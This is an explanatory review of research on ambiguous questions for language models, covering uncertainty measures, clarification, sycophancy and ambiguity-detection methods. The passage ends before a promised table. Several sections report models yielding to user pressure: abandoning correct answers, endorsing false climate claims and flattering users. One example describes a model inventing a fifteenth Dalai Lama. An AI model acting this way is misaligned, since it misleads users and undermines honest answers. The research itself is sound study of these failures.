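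The experiment used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The base versions were trained only to continue text, while the instruction-tuned versions were trained further to follow requests. For comparison, the experiment also used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with one expected answer each. The table shows the share of question pairs that the score meant to indicate epistemic error put in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5.

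| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement between the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small neural network trained on the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

All three scores worked well on the quiz questions but did little better than guessing on the ambiguous ones. They did worse as the questions became more ambiguous, and on the most ambiguous questions they tended to do worse than guessing. Estimating the true distributions from other large collections of text barely changed the results.

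Semantic entropy did not work better on larger models. On MAQA*, it scored 0.69 for the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 0.52 for the largest (27 billion). The small model had often learned none of the valid answers and guessed, so its answers varied most where it had learned least. The large model had learned more of the valid answers, so variation in its answers no longer indicated a lack of knowledge. On AmbigQA*, the scores differed little between sizes.

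The results depend on an unusual definition of error, which measures how far a model's mix of answers is from Wikipedia's. A model that always names Elsa when asked for one princess in *Frozen* is always right, but because it never names Anna, its epistemic error is about 0.9. That is higher than the 0.69 for a model that gets a clear question wrong half the time. The experiment therefore shows that the scores can't predict the distance from Wikipedia's mix, which is different from predicting whether an answer is wrong.

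Tomov and colleagues study only questions that have several valid answers, and exclude those that a clarification would resolve. For example, someone looking for the nearest station wants a particular kind, and one more word would remove the uncertainty. The researchers reworded each question in their study to ask for just one answer, so that a model would not list several, and any valid answer is acceptable. Liang and colleagues note that the line between the two types of uncertainty depends on what information counts as given.

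The proof still applies to the station question if p* is the distribution of what users mean by it. But a perfect score would then be much less useful, because a model that gave each answer exactly as often as users meant it would have no epistemic error and would still send many people to the wrong place.

### Can uncertainty predict mistakes?

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined when a model should answer an ambiguous question. It found that confidence based on repeated samples was better calibrated on such questions than the likelihood of a single answer. It also proposed that a model should work out what a question means before answering it. But its attempts to predict ambiguity from the model's own output barely beat chance, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop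 and Vlachos, 2026).

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. Unlike Tomov and colleagues, they counted an answer as right if it matched any valid answer, and tested whether uncertainty could predict wrong answers. They discarded the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if every wrong answer is discarded before any right one and 0 if the order is no better than random.

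Uncertainty predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, though it was still useful on the ambiguous ones. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy scored 0.68 on clear questions and 0.46 on ambiguous ones for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.54 and 0.30 for Qwen3-14B.

They then added information about ambiguity. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and combined the two according to how likely a question was to be ambiguous. That likelihood came either from the dataset's labels or from a separate classifier. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

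| Basis for predicting errors | Dataset | No ambiguity information | Classifier's estimate | Dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Six uncertainty scores together | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Six uncertainty scores together | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

The information helped in every row, but not much when the predictor already had all six scores. Strangely, the classifier's estimates helped semantic entropy more than the labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes or no. The classifier may also have picked up something else, such as how difficult a question is. If so, the gain from the labels is the better guide to what ambiguity itself contributes. The researchers chose their settings on the same questions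 they used for the final scores, so the figures may be slightly too high.

The gains were much larger on a third dataset, of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. With the dataset's labels, the six scores together rose from 0.499 to 0.967. But both "yes" and "no" counted as correct for the ambiguous questions, so knowing that a question was ambiguous meant knowing that either answer would count as correct.

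In one of their examples, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 and 21, because the game has 256 levels but stops getting harder after the 21st. A predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 73.8 per cent chance of being wrong. Adding the ambiguity estimate lowered this to almost zero. The answer counted as correct, but it would still have misled a user who wanted the other number.

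### Does the spread of answers increase?

In the same study, Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether confidence falls by measuring how well the entropy of a model's grouped answers separates ambiguous AmbigQA questions from clear ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random ambiguous question has higher entropy than a random clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The five models scored between 0.49 and 0.54, so their answers were hardly more varied when a question was ambiguous.

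Mistakes in AmbigQA's labels probably lower these figures a little. The models also give varied answers to clear questions when they don't know the answer, which hides the effect of ambiguity. A third, more worrying explanation is that a model may choose the same reading every time, so its answers don't vary even when the question is ambiguous.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence fell on ambiguous questions in some cases. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer, one has several valid answers, and one is missing a detail that the answer depends on. For instance, a question about which club first won three named football tournaments became one about "those tournaments", with no earlier message naming them. They gave the questions to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B,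 Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

The models overwhelmingly picked an interpretation and answered. Some models stuck to one interpretation across samples, while others switched between several, so agreement between samples was a poor guide to whether the question was clear. Token probabilities have a similar problem, according to the researchers, because a model can give a high probability to a general reply that fits several interpretations.

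Instruction tuning seems to reduce the spread. In Tomov and colleagues' experiment, the entropy of the instruction-tuned models fell to zero on most questions, even when several answers were valid. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes the same pattern with open requests such as "Think of a food". The base model spread its choices over many foods, while the instruction-tuned model's were much more concentrated, and it had in effect selected a topic before writing the first word.

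Programming tasks can have the same problem. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) took up to 25 samples from coding models for each underspecified task and found cases in which all the programs followed the same interpretation of the task. A system that asks for clarification only when its samples disagree would not ask in these cases. The problem affected both open and closed models, including on tasks they could not have seen in training.

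Ambiguity increases the spread of a model's outputs in some settings. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) had models translate ambiguous and unambiguous Chinese sentences. Every model's translations had higher semantic entropy when the sentences were ambiguous, although the difference was smaller for instruction-tuned models. Ambiguity may be easier to detect in translations than in short answers because a translator often has to choose between readings that the original leaves open.

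The wording of a question also affects how much a model's answers vary. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), four models answered open survey questions, such as what their occupation was, 200 times each. Using ten paraphrases instead of one fixed wording raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 on average, roughly the difference between three equally likely answers and eight. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. So a model that gives the same answer 200 times may still give a different one when the user rephrases the question. If the question is ambiguous, some of the added variety could come from paraphrases that favour one reading, so more spread isn't always a better measurement.

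### Sure of the answer but not of the question

A confident answer can be correct and still be overconfident about what the user wanted. The chance that a reply gives the user what they need is roughly

P(the model has the right reading) × P(the answer is correct for that reading)

If 60 per cent of people who ask for the nearest station want a train, and the model is 99 per cent sure where the railway station is, the chance that its directions to that station help is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59 per cent. A stated confidence of 99 per cent is accurate for the railway station's location, but 40 points too high for the chance that the user will get to the right place.

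Most of the studies above can't detect this kind of overconfidence, because they count an answer as correct if it is right under at least one reading. When a question was missing a detail, Goloburda and colleagues instead counted a reply as correct only if it asked for clarification or declined to answer. The models rarely did either, so a good confidence measure had to be lower for these questions than for clear ones that the model answered correctly.

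Stated confidence was the best type of measure on this test for Qwen 2.5 14B and the second best for Gemma 3 12B, and it generally worked better in larger models. There is evidence that models state confidence that is far too high, but it can still fall when a question is ambiguous. A model that reports 95 per cent for clear questions and 85 per cent for ambiguous ones is badly calibrated, but a system could still use the difference to decide when to ask for clarification. That only works if the numbers vary, and Qwen3-4B rated its confidence at 5 in nearly all of Mazzaccara and colleagues' stories.

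Goloburda and colleagues' questions also make it unusually easy to notice that information is missing, because they use phrases like "those tournaments" that obviously refer to something not given. The result therefore doesn't show that stated confidence would fall for a question like "Who played Annie?", which looks complete even though it has a second reading.

A warning can help a model adjust its confidence, at least in a different kind of task. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models estimated a mathematical function from a few points that many functions would fit. With a neutral prompt, their uncertainty often didn't rise where the points left the most room for alternatives. When the prompt mentioned that the data didn't determine the function, their uncertainty matched this room better. The improvement was much smaller when a model made all its estimates together than when it made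 them one at a time.

Lower confidence is not always an improvement. Nikas and colleagues asked a model when the current Dalai Lama was born, and it correctly answered 1935 with a confidence of 5 out of 5. When they pushed its internal state towards ambiguity, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 4 and said that the question was slightly ambiguous. It justified this by inventing a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965.

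## Why do models answer instead of asking, and is it sycophancy?

Nobody has established why language models usually answer ambiguous questions instead of asking about them. Training may reward replies that look complete, and tests may reward guesses. Training data may also contain few examples of clarifying questions, and users may often be happy with a guess. More than one of these explanations is probably right. It isn't clear that this habit is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Most sycophancy research is about how models respond when a user states an opinion, and a question like "Where is the nearest station?" doesn't state one.

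Models' failure to ask must come from their default behavior, since inability doesn't explain it well. GPT-4.1 almost never asked in Su and Cardie's study, but it asked in most of its first replies when its instructions offered a choice between answering and asking.

### Do raters prefer replies that look complete?

Most chatbots go through preference training. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Position*. People choose the better reply in each of many pairs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

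Suppose a rater compares two replies to the station question, one that gives directions to a railway station and one that asks which kind of station the user wants. The rater isn't looking for a station, so the directions seem more complete than a question that delays the answer. The rater also doesn't see what happens when a driver who needs fuel follows those directions to a railway station. If most raters choose the directions, the chatbot learns to give directions instead of asking.

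Su and Cardie argue that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity when showing it doesn't earn a high reward. Their experiments can't confirm this, because they tested only finished models and did not look at any ratings.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. It found that in conversations, models did less than people to establish common ground, which includes asking clarifying and follow-up questions. Training on preference data reduced this behaviour further. The models it tested are now several generations old, and more recent studies that follow models through each stage of training have measured sycophancy rather than how often models ask questions.

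Raters may also lack a stable preference for complete replies. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. People probably disagree more about harm than about directions, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse reply are reliable. But a rater who takes "helpful" to mean easy to act on has an obvious reason to mark down a clarifying question, and different instructions might change that.

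### Do tests reward guessing?

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that under this scoring a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits when it doesn't know. A model that answers will also score higher than one that asks a clarifying question, which earns nothing. In the invented station example, 60 per cent of users want a train and the model is 99 per cent sure where the railway station is. A direct answer earns an average of 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 points if the test accepts only the reading the user intended, and 0.99 points if it accepts any reading.

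A small penalty for wrong answers would not change this. With a one-point penalty, guessing would still earn 0.594 − 0.406 = 0.188 points on average. Asking would score as well as guessing only if the penalty were about 1.5 points.

A test changes a model only if developers train or select models to do well on it. Some training uses the same scoring, rewarding a model whenever its final answer to a mathematics or programming problem passes an automatic check. Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in reasoning made two open models abstain less often, which fits this explanation, although they measured abstention rather than asking.

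### Do models copy what they read, or give users what they want?

A model first learns to continue ordinary text. On a quiz page or a list of frequently asked questions, the answer comes straight after the question, and an encyclopedia writer can't ask the reader anything. Some text does include clarifying questions. Su and Cardie mention ClarQ, a collection of them that other researchers took from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Such exchanges are probably rare compared with plain answers, but it is unclear how rare or how much that matters.

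The last explanation is that a guess is often what the user wants. A direct answer immediately satisfies the 60 people who want a train, and a user who wanted something else can say so. If guessing is good judgement, models should guess less when no reading is clearly more likely than the others. Ellinger and Groh's conversation about a helicopter and an owl is close to such a case. GPT-4o rarely asked what "it" meant there, but it often hedged or explained how both fly, which may suit a user just as well. Good judgement can't explain why GPT-4o mini usually did neither.

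These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer complete replies | A model asks less after preference training than just before it, and raters mark down clarifying questions even when they agree that the original question was ambiguous. |
| Tests reward guesses | A model asks less after training on problems with checkable answers, and asks more again when wrong answers cost points. |
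| Training text contains little asking back | A base model rarely asks, even when the text it continues is a conversation. Adding conversations with clarifying questions to its training text makes it ask more. |
| Users want a guess | Few users correct the model's reading, and models guess less when the readings are equally likely. |

Comparing a base model with its preference-trained version is difficult because a base model that receives a question may write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, discarded outputs in which a model made up questions of its own, which base models did especially often. Counting those questions as requests for clarification would overstate how often base models ask for it.

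### What sycophancy research measures

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the usual starting point for sycophancy research, found sycophancy in several commercial chatbots. It also found that people, and the models that predict their choices, often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply. This is good evidence that raters can reward a reply for something other than accuracy. But those replies agreed with the user, so the result doesn't show that raters also prefer replies that guess what an ambiguous question means without saying so.

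Later studies divide sycophancy into types. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. Social sycophancy means protecting the user's self-image, for example by telling someone who has behaved badly that they did nothing wrong.

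Shapira and colleagues tested factual sycophancy in two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, and in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They used multiple-choice questions and added a claim supporting a different answer from the model's own. They attributed the claim either to the user or to a more credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. On half of the questions, the model's own answer was wrong and the claim was right. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the claimed answer 78 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 98 per cent when it came from the credible source. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was much less likely than Sonnet 5 to accept a wrong claim, but also much less likely to accept a correct one.

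They also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. One version of the prompt said that the user would see the answer, and the other said that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both, so the models did not seem to be adjusting their answers to their audience. Approval could still be the original cause, because a model that learned to agree with people during preference training might keep doing so even when the user won't see the answer.

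### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Yang and colleagues compared versions of three open models from successive stages of training. Each model started as a base model, learned to imitate example replies, and then went through preference training. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage that rewarded answers for passing an automatic check. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. The opinion test measures how often it agrees with a user's stated views, and the social test measures how often it protects the user's self-image.

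| Test | Model | Base | After example replies | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
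| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The example replies had a much larger effect on the opinion and social tests. For OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most in the final stage, which was meant to reward correct answers rather than agreeable ones. Raters could still have had an indirect influence if earlier chatbots wrote some of the example replies, because the new model may have copied habits those chatbots learned from raters.

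*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the high SycEval scores for base models. The researchers gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they were least certain about.

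The wording of the objections probably explains much of the difference. SycEval starts with a plain objection and moves on to claims of expertise, made-up arguments and fake citations, and the later objections name a different answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (*Are You Sure You're Sure?*, 2026) found that naming an answer made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. SycEval and Yao and colleagues' experiment both included the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. On SycEval, it gave way in 59 per cent of cases. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, it rarely gave way to the plain objection but switched about half the time when the user named another answer.

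The two studies found no consistent effect of preference training on how often models give in to users. Tülu 3 gave in less often after it in both studies, while OLMo models gave in more often. Researchers long blamed preference training for sycophancy without checking the earlier training stages, so research on whether it also causes silent guessing needs to check those stages.

### Is a silent guess sycophantic?

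A silent guess is not sycophantic under the definition of factual sycophancy. Someone who asks for the nearest station has made no claim, so the model can't endorse a false one. Its answer may also be accurate for the reading it chose.

The social definition of sycophancy comes closer to covering this behavior. One part of the social test in Yang and colleagues' study counts a reply as sycophantic if it accepts the user's premise instead of challenging it. Someone who asks "Who played Annie?" seems to assume there is only one Annie, and a direct answer leaves that assumption unchallenged. However, another part of the test counts avoiding direct guidance as sycophantic, so a model that replied "Which film do you mean?" might do better on the first measure and worse on the second.

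A silent guess and a sycophantic reply may still share a cause, if raters reward both for making a good first impression. But they would remain different behaviours, and fixing one might not help with the other. For example, training a model to resist false claims does not teach it to ask which station someone wants.

But a silent guess sometimes leads directly to sycophancy. A user who asks "Am I in the wrong?" may want an honest opinion or comfort. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that models underestimate how often people want information rather than reassurance. When researchers asked models what they assumed about such users, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. People expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person, but models learn from conversations between people. In these cases,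 the model flatters users because it misreads what they want, and a clarifying question could prevent the mistake.

### When a hint decides the reading

Users often hint at what they mean, sometimes unintentionally. If someone asks, "Where is the nearest station? I think it's on Mill Road," and only the police station is on Mill Road, the hint may settle which station they mean. Following it isn't sycophantic, because users know best what they mean. They can still be wrong about the location, so if the police station has moved, the model should assume they mean the police station and correct the address.

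Yao and colleagues' method suggests why hints should matter more when a question is ambiguous. They measured how far a suggestion reduced a model's preference for its own answer over the suggested one:

push = log(p₀(own) / p₀(suggested)) − log(p(own) / p(suggested))

Here p₀ and p are the probabilities before and after the suggestion. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its original lead, the first of the two logarithms.

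After post-training (all training after the base stage), a claim by the user or a professor that an answer was correct raised the odds that OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral would give it by a factor of about 7 to 55, compared with a bare mention of the same answer. In the invented station example, the railway is four times as likely as the police station, so even a factor of 7 in favor of the police station would make it the more likely reading. If a question has one clear meaning and the model gives the right answer 330 times the probability of the suggested one, even a factor of 55 would not be enough to reverse the order. This is only an illustration, because Yao and colleagues measured competing answers rather than competing readings.

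Merely mentioning an option also swayed models. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which option is correct, but it shifted models toward B at least half as much as a professor's statement that the answer was B. So if a user mentions a train journey and later asks for directions to "the station", a model might take the earlier mention as a sign of what they mean and direct them to the railway station when they want the police station.

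### Giving way, or changing to another reading?

When a user objects to an answer, a model that changes it may be yielding to pressure. If the question was ambiguous, it may instead have realised that the user meant something else. Suppose a user asks "Who played Annie?" and the model gives the 1982 film a probability of 0.6, the 2014 film 0.3 and the 1999 film 0.1. It names Aileen Quinn, from the 1982 film, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." Suppose also that users object 5 per cent of the time when the answer fits the film they meant, and 80 per cent of the time when it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user meant the 1982 film is now

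(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.09

The objection contains no argument and names no other actress, but it is strong evidence that the model chose the wrong film. The 2014 film is now the most likely one, with a probability of about 0.69, so changing the answer to Quvenzhané Wallis is sensible. Asking which film the user means would be even better.

If the original question had specified the 1982 film and the model was 99 per cent sure of its answer, the same objection would lower its confidence only to about 86 per cent, so it should keep its answer. A sycophancy test that accepts only Aileen Quinn would count a change of answer as sycophantic whether or not the question specified the film.

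The model's wording can show which kind of change has happened. A model that says "In the 2014 film, it was Quvenzhané Wallis" has given a new reading, while one that says "I apologise, it was Quvenzhané Wallis" has withdrawn a correct statement about the 1982 film and may leave the user believing something false. Tests often require answers too short to show this difference. Gupta and colleagues quote SycEval's plain objection, which ends "Just give me the correct answer with a CONCISE response!!!", and Yao and colleagues' models had to answer with a single letter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that with enough space to reason, models that faced an objection corrected their own mistakes more than they gave up right answers.

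Newer studies try to separate sycophancy from sensible revision, but their methods would need changes for ambiguous questions. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) distinguishes models that give in because they are uncertain from models that give in even though they know the answer. A model that knows the actress in each of the three films, and changes its answer because it misjudged which film the user meant, could look like the second kind.

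*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's estimates when nobody gives an opinion, when a third party does and when the user does. It treats the extra shift towards the user's view as sycophancy. This is reasonable for the tasks in the paper, such as predicting how a conversation will end, because the user has no special knowledge of the outcome. But users know what they meant by an ambiguous question, so a model should give their words more weight than a stranger's. The second part of the method would be easier to apply to ambiguous questions. It checks whether a model's final estimate follows from the model's own estimates of the probabilities in Bayes' rule.

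*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses three answers for each question: the model's original answer, a wrong answer that the user asserts, and a third answer that a supplied text supports. The model's choice shows whether it kept its answer, gave in to the user or followed the evidence. In the *Annie* example, a user might object with "Wasn't it Quvenzhané Wallis?", which is right for the 2014 film, or with "Wasn't it Cameron Diaz?", which is wrong for all three films, since she played Miss Hannigan. A model has changed its reading of the question if it accepts only Wallis, and has given in if it accepts both.

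Ambiguity doesn't justify every change of answer. UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disputed correct statements about the climate. After repeated challenges, every model endorsed false statements, including that CO₂ is not the main driver of climate change, which is false on any reading of the question. This part of the study covered 15 models, and when a model gave way, it did so after the first objection in about 80 per cent of cases, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026).

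Researchers could use AmbigQA for a direct comparison by raising the same objection to a model's answers to the ambiguous questions and to their unambiguous rewrites. If the model revises its answers to the ambiguous questions but keeps its correct answers to the rewrites, it is responding to what the user may have meant. A model that gives way equally often on both is yielding to pressure. A search in early December 2026 found no study that had tried this.

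## How can a system detect that a question is ambiguous?

No method reliably detects ambiguity in the short factual questions that people type into search engines. Some of the better results come from having a model write several clarified versions of a question and checking whether its answers to them differ. The least demanding method adds one request to the model, while others add dozens. One method needs the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI don't share with outsiders.

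### Asking the model outright

The simplest way to detect ambiguity is to ask a model, yes or no, whether the user's question has more than one meaning. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues tested this on five models in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), giving each model a relevant passage and six labelled examples. The largest, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, was right 47 to 54 per cent of the time on three datasets, which is about as good as guessing. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor combining several verdicts reliably helped.

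Newer models have done no better when asked how likely a question is to be ambiguous. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.52 for GPT-4 on AmbigQA. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.51 on AmbiEnt, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another and some of the sentences are ambiguous.

### Examining the spread of answers

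If a model keeps giving several different answers to the same question, the question may have several readings. Entropy alone can't distinguish an ambiguous question from one where the model simply lacks the answer, so Shi and colleagues also look at how often each answer appears. One of their questions is "Who is the original artist of sound of silence?", and the accompanying passage mentions both an album by Simon & Garfunkel and Dami Im's song for the 2016 Eurovision Song Contest.

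In one method, researchers ask the model to list every plausible answer, repeat the request several times and count how often each answer appears. An answer that recurs probably belongs to a real reading of the question, while one that appears only once or twice is more likely to be a mistake. The researchers then calculate the entropy of the answers several times, using a different minimum count each time to exclude rare answers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, uses these values to judge whether the question is ambiguous. The researchers train it on only six labelled questions, which they reshuffle into hundreds of training cases.

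With the largest Llama 2 model, the random forest was right 65, 62 and 71 per cent of the time on the three datasets. A simple cut-off on entropy scored 62, 60 and 62 per cent. On ASQA, a dataset built from AmbigQA, the cut-off wrongly flagged 32 per cent of the questions and the random forest 25 per cent. For example, one clear question was who sang "Climb Ev'ry Mountain" in *The Sound of Music*. The model's answers included Rodgers and Hammerstein, who wrote the musical, and these mistakes raised the entropy.

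The method depends heavily on good documents. About 57 per cent of the ASQA questions are ambiguous, so a system that called every question ambiguous would be right 57 per cent of the time. The random forest's accuracy was 65 per cent when the researchers supplied the right passages, but only 59 per cent when a search tool chose them. With the search tool's passages, it flagged about 95 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but also most of the clear ones.

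### Comparing clarified versions of the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate ambiguity from ignorance by changing the question. One model writes several clarified versions of it, and another answers each version several times. If the answers differ between versions, the original question was probably ambiguous. If they vary just as much within each version, the model probably doesn't know the answer. Hou and colleagues write this as

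H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

Here X is the question, Y the answer and C the clarification. The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The last term is the entropy of the answers to each clarified version of the question, averaged over those versions. The difference, I(Y; C | X), is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification, and it is used as the measure of ambiguity.

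The invented example in the table compares two questions that each produce three answers equally often.

| | "Who played Annie?" | A clear question about an obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified versions | One for each of three films | Three rewordings with the same meaning |
| Answers | One actress per film, always the same one | The same three guesses for every version, equally often |
| Total entropy | 1.10 | 1.10 |
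| Average entropy within a version | 0 | 1.10 |
| Mutual information (ambiguity) | 1.10 | 0 |

In practice, clear questions rarely score zero, because rewording a question can change a model's guesses even when its meaning stays the same. In the experiment, GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answered 200 questions from AmbigQA. The clear questions averaged 0.28 and the ambiguous ones 0.67. The AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for both semantic entropy and asking outright.

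When Hou and colleagues used the dataset's own human-written clarifications instead of GPT-4's, the AUROC rose to 0.90. This suggests the hardest part is thinking of the other readings. The human clarifications gave the method a somewhat unfair advantage, though, because annotators wrote them when they labelled the questions as ambiguous. With model-written clarifications, the method did better on a set of deliberately vague instructions, where it reached an AUROC of 0.81 using GPT-3.5, probably because the missing details were more obvious.

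*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) objects to having a model reword the question on more basic grounds, because the model has to understand the question first and may settle on one reading in the process. If a model rewords "Where is the nearest station?" five times and always writes "railway station", the answers will agree and the question will look clear. The paper's method therefore alters the question without interpreting it first, and the paper reports that this separates ambiguous from clear questions more reliably than rewording or sampling answers.

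Another weakness is that Hou and colleagues' method treats any two answers as either the same or different. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, allow for partial similarity, so that "extremely high" is closer to "somewhat high" than to "moderate". They put the similarities between all the answers in a matrix, divide it by the number of answers, and take the entropy of its eigenvalues (numbers that summarise the matrix). For two answers, the entropy is 0 if they mean the same thing, 0.56 if their similarity is 0.5 (which gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25), and 0.69 if they have nothing in common. They report that this method detects ambiguity better than all-or-nothing grouping.

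### Simulating what the user might have meant

A question can have a second reading that hardly anyone intends. Someone who says "She's from Boston" almost certainly doesn't mean Boston, Georgia. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) therefore try to predict whether a clarifying question would improve the answer. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write a clarifying question and then, playing the user, answer it ten times. The score is the semantic entropy of the ten replies.

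One example is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model generates a clarifying question about whether the user means awards she won or was nominated for. Four of the five simulated replies shown are for awards she won, and one is for nominations. The probabilities are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

Zhang and Choi tested whether INTENT-SIM could pick out the cases where clarification would turn a wrong answer into a right one. They used GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models for question answering (AmbigQA), translation, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. On AmbigQA with GPT-3, it scored 0.628, while the entropy of ordinary sampled answers scored 0.625. When each method chose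 30 per cent of the questions to clarify, both achieved 49 per cent of the improvement from clarifying every question.

The scores are low partly because the system has to predict whether clarification would help, which is harder than detecting ambiguity. Clarifying an ambiguous question doesn't help if the model has already guessed what the user meant or doesn't know the answer to the clarified question. The same model also simulates the users, so their replies are unlikely to include a reading it doesn't think of.

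### Finding the ambiguous words

A score for the whole question doesn't show the user which part to change. ShaQ, a method from Lee and colleagues, divides the score among the words responsible. In their example, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the model has to say whether he went there to deposit money. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river.

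ShaQ uses language models for four jobs. They find the ambiguous phrases, write possible meanings for each one, answer the question under every combination of meanings, and group the answers. The method then calculates each phrase's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it:

φₖ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {k}) − v(A)]

Here n is the number of ambiguous phrases, and v(A) is how much the entropy of the answers falls when the phrases in A are clarified. The sum covers every group A that leaves out phrase k. With two phrases, the formula averages the effect of clarifying a phrase before the other and after it.

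Suppose all four combinations in the bank example are equally likely, and the model answers "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution. A quarter of the answers are "yes", which gives an entropy of 0.56. Clarifying either phrase first removes 0.22, and clarifying the other removes the remaining 0.35. Each phrase's Shapley value is the average of these two amounts, about 0.28, and the two values add up to the total of 0.56. If each phrase were credited with the entropy it removes when clarified last, the values would add up to 0.69, which is more than the total entropy.

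The table compares ShaQ with other methods on AmbigQA. The figures are AUROCs.

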